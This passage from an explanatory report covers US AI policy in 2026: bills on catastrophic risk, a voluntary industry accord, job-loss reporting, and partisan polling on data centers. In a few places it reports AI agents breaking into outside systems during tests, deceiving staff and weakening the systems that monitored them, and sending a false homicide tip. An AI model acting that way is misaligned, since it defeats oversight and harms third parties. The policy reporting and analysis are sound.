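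By contrast, at least 17 of the 22 Republicans in New York's state senate, where Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, voted for the RAISE Act, although it then included a ban on releasing dangerous models. Among senators who voted, the parties' rates of support differed by at most six percentage points. This is the best recorded evidence that Republicans can accept a strong law on catastrophic risk. But the vote came near the end of the session, when legislators rush through hundreds of bills, and some of those Republicans may not have considered the bill carefully. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million.

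Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. In September 2026, Newsom also signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues.

### A federal testing program

In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators behind the GUARD Act on companion chatbots, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a program at the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear secrets, to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile groups. A company that released such a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would also give Congress options for permanent oversight, possibly including nationalizing superintelligence (AI far more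 capable than people).

Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a licensing system for AI in 2023.

The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill never got a floor vote, so its opponents haven't had to identify themselves. The strongest resistance to mandates of this kind came from Republican leaders. In the month the bill was introduced, Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask for exemptions from existing federal rules. The White House had also made deregulation a central part of its AI plan that July. These facts don't show what Cruz or Trump thought of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill itself, but they help explain why a bipartisan bill could go a year without a vote.

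By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal had better evidence. According to Solender, they wrote to congressional leaders that month that break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc such systems could cause. They asked for a vote and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

### The summer's incidents and the September warnings

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task with little supervision, often by using other software. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests. The public first saw this mainly as a cybersecurity problem. In September, as Lau and colleagues describe, public debate turned to whether people could keep control of AI at all.

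Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic early that month. In a widely shared post, he accused both companies of rushing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". A day later Anthropic reported that, for the fourth time, one of its models had got into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said he would match the promise. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar commitments.

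The break-ins are strong evidence that companies couldn't reliably contain their agents during tests. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, because an agent that enters a website while pursuing its assigned task hasn't necessarily resisted control, and none of these incidents caused mass harm. Some incidents disclosed in October came closer to a loss of control. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays an OpenAI report that agents working on the company's own code had tried to deceive staff and weaken the systems that monitored them. Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia.

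### Trump's "hoax" post

On September 14, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and compared it with the investigation of his ties to Russia and his two impeachments. He argued that no industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, that China's president had said his country would do nothing to hinder AI, and that AI and data centers would produce more economic growth than oil or the internet.

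It is odd for companies to ask for rules that would hurt them, but either side can use this as evidence. Zoë Baird, who worked in Biden's Commerce Department, draws the opposite conclusion in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). She argues that when an industry warns that its own products could be catastrophic, the debate about whether government must act should be over. Neither inference is safe, because a company can sincerely fear its product and also prefer rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to meet.

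Trump's post was a clear elite cue because it put fear of AI in the same category as accusations that most Republicans already rejected. Five days later, he made the partisan message explicit by blaming "Radical Left Dumocrats" for rising concern about data centers and AI risk. Between the two statements, 73% of Republicans in AIPI's poll still said they prioritized safety over innovation.

Not all Republicans in Congress followed him either. Two days after the post, John Kennedy spoke for the kill-switch bill on the Senate floor, warning that a system able to improve itself might escape human control. Hawley kept asking for mandatory testing. But Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House schedule, had already told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News'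 *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but he did not delay it.

### The Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The most likely route to a law that fall was a Senate bill on catastrophic risk that Cruz was negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, with help from Majority Leader John Thune. On September 10, senators from both parties looked ready to introduce it within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns.

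By September 29 the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said the committee could take it up only after the election, and that this frustrated him.

In a speech on the Senate floor that same day, Cruz said a federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, and that he wanted independent judges to have a role. Most Democrats had been resisting preemption of state laws all year. So the negotiators could agree that catastrophic risk deserved a law and still disagree about what the states should give up for it and how much power a federal agency should have. The approaching midterms also made a deal harder. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the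 elections had essentially gone.

### Two bills, two objections

Kennedy's kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the company, not the government, decide when to use the switch. Rand Paul objected on September 16, mostly to the bill's breadth. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports that he also feared Congress could kill innovation by acting too quickly.

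Paul's example shows a real drafting problem, but a solvable one. SB 1047 also required a way to shut models down, and its $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all medical software. It is harder to know whether a switch would work. It should stop an agent running on its developer's own computers if someone notices the trouble in time. It would be much less effective against a model that criminals had copied, or one whose weights anyone can download.

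The second bill was Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz was the senator who blocked it, on September 29. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to:

- put safety plans in place;
- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours when national security is in immediate danger.

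Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports Cruz's objections to the bill. He thought it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he framed AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said that Congress shouldn't legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". But he told the Senate that he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on his own bill.

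Warner said he hadn't met a senator in either party who thought Congress could do nothing. That may well be true, but Paul and Cruz both supported doing something, in Paul's case a study, and each still stopped a bill. Paul was worried about how many products Kennedy's mandate would cover, while Cruz was worried about who would hold power under Warner's, so a narrower bill might satisfy Paul but not Cruz.

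Even before Paul objected, senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's safety bill or a proposal by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The voluntary accord

On September 29, the same day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings.

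When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, replied on the Senate floor by asking whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would voluntarily put safety above their share value.

Companies had just made some sacrifices without a law requiring them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and three days later said it wouldn't release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is decent evidence that a company can restrain itself when the public is watching, but much weaker evidence that it will do so when public attention fades or a competitor overtakes it. An accord also has no penalty for backing out.

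The accord still narrowed the disagreement. Its text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so a Republican could support compulsory audits without contradicting what the president signed. The White House also kept adding to it. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The administration calls AI takeover a hoax, but according to Hashim and colleagues, the task force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

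Republican officials elsewhere were less willing to wait. Republican-led Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The Federal Trade Commission, under Republican chairman Andrew Ferguson, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. Both used existing law against particular companies, so no Republican had to vote for a new regulator.

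### The bills of December 2026

In early December, three bills on frontier models were circulating, in addition to Lieu and Moran's older kill-switch bill. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act after the election. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

| Bill | Sponsors | What developers would have to do | What the government could do |
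|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Undergo evaluation by independent organizations; no binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model, with checks by independent organizations | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Admit government evaluators; meet federal safety standards; report incidents; answer for harm their models do to others | Fine companies, block a release, halt a model in an emergency, limit how fast capabilities grow |
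| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Build in a kill switch that a person can activate | Require the switch |

The first three would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ most in who does the testing and what happens afterward. Under the SAFE AI draft, government staff inside the companies would test models before anyone, including the company's own employees, used them. Several of the year's incidents happened during tests, before any public release, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered them.

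Schiff's bill would create a license. He had been arguing since September that Congress shouldn't repeat its failure to regulate social media, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he favored truly independent monitors inside every AI company. Hashim thinks the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the two sides are closer in practice than in their speeches, though an informal arrangement can favor companies on good terms with the president.

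The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the four that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

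### Where the sponsors overlap

Testing and incident reporting have the widest support. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, and it included both measures along with independent audits. Franklin stressed that the bill applied only to a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was deliberately narrow from the start. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that an earlier draft did not directly cover most businesses that merely use AI.

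Hawley also supports mandatory testing before release, mainly for national security reasons. Thom Tillis, a more moderate Republican, suggested some form of certification, perhaps modeled on international quality standards, but would start with industry self-regulation. In his negotiations with Klobuchar, Cruz was at least willing to discuss a federal law on catastrophic risk.

Much of this agreement depended on preemption. Obernolte backed duties on developers when the bill also limited what states could do. When Trahan removed that limit in November, his name was no longer on the bill, although Trahan said they were still talking. It's hard to tell whether Obernolte supported the audits themselves or the bargain as a whole.

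Some Republicans support licensing, liability and limits on pace, but there is no sign that a majority of the party does. Hawley has backed licensing in the past and in September promised a bill to make AI companies liable for some harms. Maloy put her name to a draft with both liability and limits on growth, but her own explanation was about its milder parts. She said companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, and she praised the bill for clear rules, an outside check, and room for Utah to write its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

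The kill switch is harder to classify as bipartisan or partisan. Kennedy and Moran are both conservatives, and a required feature may appeal to Republicans who dislike a new agency, since it regulates the product rather than who may build it. But Paul, who objected, is from the same wing of the party, so the kill switch divides Republicans at least as much as it separates them from Democrats.

This evidence covers only the bills' sponsors, who volunteered and may not represent their parties. Neither chamber of Congress has held a recorded floor vote on any of these bills. A bill can be promoted as bipartisan with a single Republican sponsor, but that doesn't show where the more than 200 other House Republicans stand.

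### The case against new rules, and the replies

Republican leaders mainly argue that if American companies have to wait for approval while Chinese companies don't, China could end up with the most powerful systems and the United States would be less safe. This argument is much stronger against a limit on capabilities than against a test. Warner's 45-day review would delay developers by weeks, and they could do some of their own checks in the meantime. A binding limit on capabilities could set them back much further, and without an agreement with China it would bind only the American side.

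Baird responds that China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI, which makes an agreement possible. That is plausible, but a shared interest doesn't guarantee that either government could verify the other's compliance. Hawley responds, more practically, that testing is itself a national security measure because the government needs to know what these models can do. An American model that escapes control would also endanger Americans, whatever China was doing.

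The second argument is cost. Trump wrote that strict regulation could bankrupt the industry, and Paul worried about innovation throughout the economy. Bills that cover only the largest developers answer most of Paul's concern. They answer Trump's less fully, because delay is expensive for a company whose newest model may be out of date within months. Still, the companies that signed the accord have already promised to pay for outside auditors, so a law requiring audits would mostly make them keep a promise. (California's experience with SB 53 can't settle this, because publishing a safety plan is much cheaper than waiting for a license.)

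Critics of regulation also fear that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Compliance costs that Google can easily afford might ruin a small competitor. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, but exemptions can leave gaps. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act blocked some state rules on smaller companies without imposing matching federal duties on them.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court to block a model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and immediate risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The draft would also have preempted SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s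 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under current law.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company would update the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. The episode supports concerns about regulatory capture, but not the usual conclusion that there should be no bill. If a company's influence makes a bill too weak, the remedy is a stronger bill, or at least one that legislators write without the company. Without a bill, the main safeguard would be the company's own promises.

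### Calls for a commission

Several people have proposed a new body to work through these disagreements. Paul proposed a bipartisan study committee as an alternative to Kennedy's bill, and Kennedy treated it as a way to delay. Baird also proposes a commission, but she wants Congress to immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies while the commission works on the rest.

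Her commission would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would publish a first report within six months. It would determine what the federal government should be able to do, what AI developers and users should be responsible for, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent.

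Baird's precedents are the commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The September 11 commission had five members from each party, and Congress turned many of its recommendations into law. But it was investigating something that had already happened and that everyone agreed was a disaster, while an AI commission would first have to agree on how likely a disaster is. The House task force spent ten months on its report and avoided that question.

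Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, proposed a third version. Before the election, he privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender. They can now create it in January without Republican votes. But select committees usually give the majority party more seats, so Republicans could dismiss the committee's findings as partisan unless the leaders again divide the seats equally.

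## Job losses and data centers

Voters in both parties worry about layoffs and higher electricity bills, which are much easier to picture than an AI takeover. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have jointly proposed counting the jobs that AI eliminates, but Democrats have led efforts to make companies pay for the losses and to limit how employers use AI. Most voters in both parties don't want a data center, a building full of computers that train and run AI models, in their community. Even so, Democrats campaigned on the issue in 2026, and President Trump blamed the opposition on the left.

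### Counting the jobs

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Neither party is large enough to account for that share alone, but the level of concern could still differ considerably between them.

That November Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to find out how many jobs AI was actually eliminating. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasted their concern with the Trump administration's promotion of AI as a source of American competitiveness. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report four numbers to the Labor Department every quarter:

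- people they laid off "substantially" because AI had taken over the work;
- people they hired because of AI;
- vacancies they decided not to fill because AI could do the work;
- people they were retraining because of AI.

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end and analyze the net effect twice a year. It would also decide which privately held companies had to report.

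The question about vacancies may be the most useful, because a count of layoffs alone would miss a slowdown in hiring. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said early evidence didn't yet show broad job losses from AI. Figures for young workers in the most exposed fields are better explained by slower hiring than by layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

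The bill's weak point is that each company would decide for itself which job cuts AI had caused. An executive could blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, or not mention AI to avoid bad publicity, and the bill sets no penalty for either.

Democrats Steven Horsford of Nevada and Sara Jacobs of California introduced a House version with Republican James Moylan in June 2026 (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Moylan, the only Republican among the original sponsors, is the delegate from Guam and can't vote on the final passage of bills.

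A second Senate bill has more Republican support. Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, with Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall and Democrats John Hickenlooper and Maggie Hassan as cosponsors. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

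Better data is fairly easy to agree on, because senators can vote to collect it whether they expect mass unemployment or none. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, told the July hearing that AI "is reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing". If the data support his claim, the case for training will be stronger. If they don't, Congress will have to consider remedies on which the parties are much further apart.

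### Commissions on AI and work

Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a commission on AI and the economy in March 2026. Jay Obernolte and Jacobs introduced the House version in April. The commission would have to publish estimates of how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years. It would also have 13 months to recommend laws on education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes.

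The majority leaders of the two chambers would appoint six of the commission's voting members and the minority leaders four, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*. That formula favored Republicans when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it will favor Democrats from January 2027. The bill also requires one co-chair from each party and asks for "consensus" recommendations, so a six-member majority would face some pressure to compromise.

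Private groups have already set up their own commissions. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute, both think tanks, host it. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that a separate bipartisan task force, organized by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia, issued 19 recommendations on December 2. They cover labor data, education, access to AI, support for workers and the distribution of the gains. The emphasis is on helping workers adapt, unsurprisingly, since Nvidia profits when employers adopt AI.

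### Training, taxes and automated firing

Training has the least opposition of any remedy for job losses. The House task force recommended it in 2024, Banks wants workers to master the skills they need "in the AI economy", and Hickenlooper is preparing a bill on apprenticeships and credentials. But the parties do not agree on who should pay for it.

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed in September 2026 that the companies benefiting most from AI should pay into a federal trust fund for workers. Who pays would depend on who profits from AI, not on which employer replaces a worker with it, so this isn't quite a tax on automation. The endorsements in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) come mostly from unions and former Democratic officials. Raimondo is one of those officials, so the commission she leads with Ryan could show whether a prominent Republican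 will accept any version of the idea. Redistribution has tended to divide the parties more than AI rules do. The local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 split much further over a universal basic income than over any proposal to regulate AI.

The best record of how legislators vote on workplace AI comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, employers there can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must confirm the decision using other relevant information, and the employer must notify the worker. The penalty is $500 per violation.

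| California bill | What it does | Assembly | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 (2025) | Earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act; Newsom vetoed it | 45–17 | 28–9 |
| SB 947 (2026) | Requires human review of automated firing and discipline | 53–14 | 28–10 |
| SB 951 (2026) | Adds information about AI to the notices employers must give before mass layoffs | 56–15 | 29–10 |

The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) calls the Assembly votes on both 2026 bills party-line. The Farm Bureau opposed the bills, but committee records support its description. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) lists votes on the No Robo Bosses Act in three Senate committees, where Democrats cast all 15 votes for it and Republicans cast all five against. The Assembly split may have been slightly less complete.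 Republicans won 20 of the 80 Assembly seats in 2024, and about six of them must have missed the vote or supported the bill.

The sponsors had narrowed SB 947 a good deal by then. The successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue, limited the bill to employees, and replaced a right to copies of a year's data with a right to a description of it. None of this seems to have won over Republicans in the state senate, where votes against the bill rose from nine in May to ten in August.

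Business groups objected to the cost of compliance and the risk of penalties. The bill's author, Democrat Jerry McNerney, cited people fired because of a software error. Human review is a sensible response to such errors, though it would add little if a manager approved every automated recommendation within seconds.

The split over layoff notices is harder to explain by the bills' contents. Banks and two other Republican senators support a federal requirement to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs, while most California Republicans apparently opposed a similar requirement in SB 951. Only Democrats sponsored the California bill, and the state's union federation backed it. But the bills differ in more than their sponsors, since Banks's is part of an effort to collect data and SB 951 adds to a law under which workers can already sue employers.

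### What people dislike about data centers

A large data center can use as much electricity as a small city. Neighbors have several complaints that don't depend on believing in climate change. They worry that utilities will charge them for the new power lines and plants, that cooling systems will use up local water, that the buildings will replace farmland, and that fans and generators will be noisy.

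People concerned about climate change object that generating electricity for data centers adds to emissions, wherever the centers are. A developer that builds its own gas plant may reassure people worried about their electricity bills, but it makes the emissions problem worse.

Voters' most common worry about data centers is higher electricity bills. Lundry, a pollster who tracked the year's local votes, collects the evidence in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). In an October survey that TrueDot.ai ran and OpenAI paid for, 23% of registered voters named higher bills as their main worry about data centers. Harms from AI itself and strain on the power grid each got 15%, and water use got 13%. None of these four answers is about climate. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new data center nearby to raise their electric bill.

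Americans have also become more worried about AI's effects on the environment over the past year, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But "environment" can mean a local river or the climate, so the finding doesn't show that Republicans have become more worried about emissions.

### How the question changes the answer

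Gallup reported in May 2026 that 70% of Americans opposed the construction of data centers in their communities. Two later polls give figures by party, and they asked about different things:

| Poll | What respondents opposed | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | Building data centers to power AI | 61% | 75% | 47% | 28 points |
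| CBS News exit poll, November 2026 | A data center in their community | 76% | 87% | 62% | 25 points |

Both results are polarized by the 20-point yardstick. The November result is also cross-party, since majorities of both parties opposed a data center in their own community. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) relays a description of the opposition as "the most bipartisan issue since beer," which somewhat overstates the agreement, given the 25-point gap between the parties.

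People object much more to a data center nearby than to data centers in general. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The 25-point difference in opposition between the national and town questions is as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the exit poll.

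### The vote in Wilmington, Ohio

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, in southwestern Ohio, approved four rezonings to allow data centers on about 546 acres of rural land. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning, with about 80% against.

The ballots don't record anyone's party, but Republicans must have helped overturn the rezonings. If Republicans cast 50 of every 100 votes and everyone else voted to overturn, reaching 80 would still take 30 of the 50 Republicans, or 60%. The Republican share of the vote was probably higher than half, since Trump won the surrounding county by roughly three to one in 2024. If Republicans cast 75 of every 100 votes, at least 55 of them, or 73%, must have voted to overturn.

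The Wilmington deal had already fallen through, so voters there weren't giving up a definite offer of jobs or tax revenue. But in Ashville, Ohio, where the village had agreed to two data centers and a gas plant, about 80% of voters also rejected the deal, even though that meant giving up a definite offer.

Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states that day. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

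| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Specific projects | 6 | 79% |
| Complete bans | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary bans | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

These places aren't a fair sample of the country, because a town usually holds such a vote only when someone is already angry about a project. The results are better evidence of what local Republicans will do when a project is close by than of what Republicans want nationally. A vote for a zoning ban in Ohio is also a long way from support for the national moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. Their bill would stop construction until the government could review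 AI products, and would give the public half of the largest AI companies, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

### How the issue became partisan

In the September 19 post blaming the left for concern about AI, Trump called the campaign against data centers one of the left's hoaxes and wrote that it had largely failed once communities saw the salaries and tax revenue. But nearly half of Republicans had just said in a New York Times/Siena poll that they opposed building data centers, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also disagreed with Trump, saying that the companies had dug their own grave.

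Meanwhile, Democratic-led states were restricting the industry. New York paused permits for large projects, and Newsom signed seven laws on September 21 about data centers' energy and water use, as Lau and colleagues report.

Democratic candidates made data centers a campaign issue in several states. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's ads called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Husted had worked with Democrats on chatbots and AI's effects on jobs, but he lost by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals and beat Abbott, despite his break with Trump. The Democrat who won the governor's race in Georgia also included opposition to data centers in the party's platform, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

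Whether the issue won those races is less clear. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) emphasizes that majority. But 90% gave the same answer about government corruption and 89% about the cost of living. In the TrueDot survey, only 3% named data centers as the most important issue.

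TrueDot also tested the wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33% said yes. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but a comparison between two random halves of the same sample would be hard to bias. The NBC question was more like the first version, so its 56% probably overstates the effect.

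CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. Democrats were already more likely to oppose one, so the issue may not have determined their votes. Most Republicans who opposed one still voted Republican. In a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). This suggests that voters had begun to associate the issue with one party, although Climate Power had a reason to publicize the result.

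### Did Republican opposition fall?

There is no good evidence that Trump's September 19 post reduced Republican opposition to data centers. Republican opposition was 47% in the poll published just before the post and 62% in the exit poll six weeks later. But the first poll asked about building data centers in general and the second about building them in the respondent's own community, and a similar change in wording made a 25-point difference in New Jersey. Republican opposition could therefore have fallen between the two polls without these figures showing it.

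A collapse in Republican opposition is easier to rule out. If Republicans had accepted Trump's view that the opposition was a left-wing hoax, there would not have been a clear Republican majority against local data centers in November, and the Wilmington vote would have been much closer. Trump's post may have affected Republicans' views of national AI policy more than their views of a local building site. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the post to find out.

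### The case for building, and who pays for the power

Supporters of data centers argue that the country needs them to stay ahead in AI, and that towns gain construction work and tax revenue. The local argument is weakest where the town has waived property taxes, because a finished data center employs few people for its size.

A data center can also lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and recovers it from 100,000 homes, at $1,000 each. If a data center connects without needing new equipment and pays $20 million a year toward the grid, each home's share falls to $800. But if serving the data center adds $50 million a year to the utility's spending, and it still pays only $20 million, each home's share rises to $1,300. The dispute over bills is largely about how much new equipment a project needs and who pays for it.

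In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask for electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. In March, at an event Trump hosted, several large technology companies signed a pledge to supply or buy their own power and pay for the grid upgrades they need. So the White House had treated higher bills as a reasonable concern six months before Trump called the opposition a hoax.

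The pledge is voluntary, and even a company that keeps it can raise other people's bills if its demand pushes up the price of power across a region. The pledge also doesn't address water or noise. Ohio's utility regulator has gone further on cost. Since 2025, it has required new large data centers served by AEP Ohio, one of the state's main utilities, to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data center turns out not to need.

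Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a similar protection in November. Under their measure, developers of very large data centers must post a bond before they can get a tax break, and they can lose that money if they don't keep their commitments. The measure passed with 87% of the vote, more than the average for outright bans.

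## Party gaps in national polls, 2021 to 2026

In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans at the time, though Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) treated the near-tie as a new consensus. In 2026, Democrats gave the more worried answers to most questions about AI's risks.

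### Concern since 2021

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. The national figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and most of the party figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

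| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | About 46% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| December 2022 | 38% | – | – | Republicans |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| August 2024 | 51% | – | – | Republicans |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| June 2026 | 52% | – | – | – |

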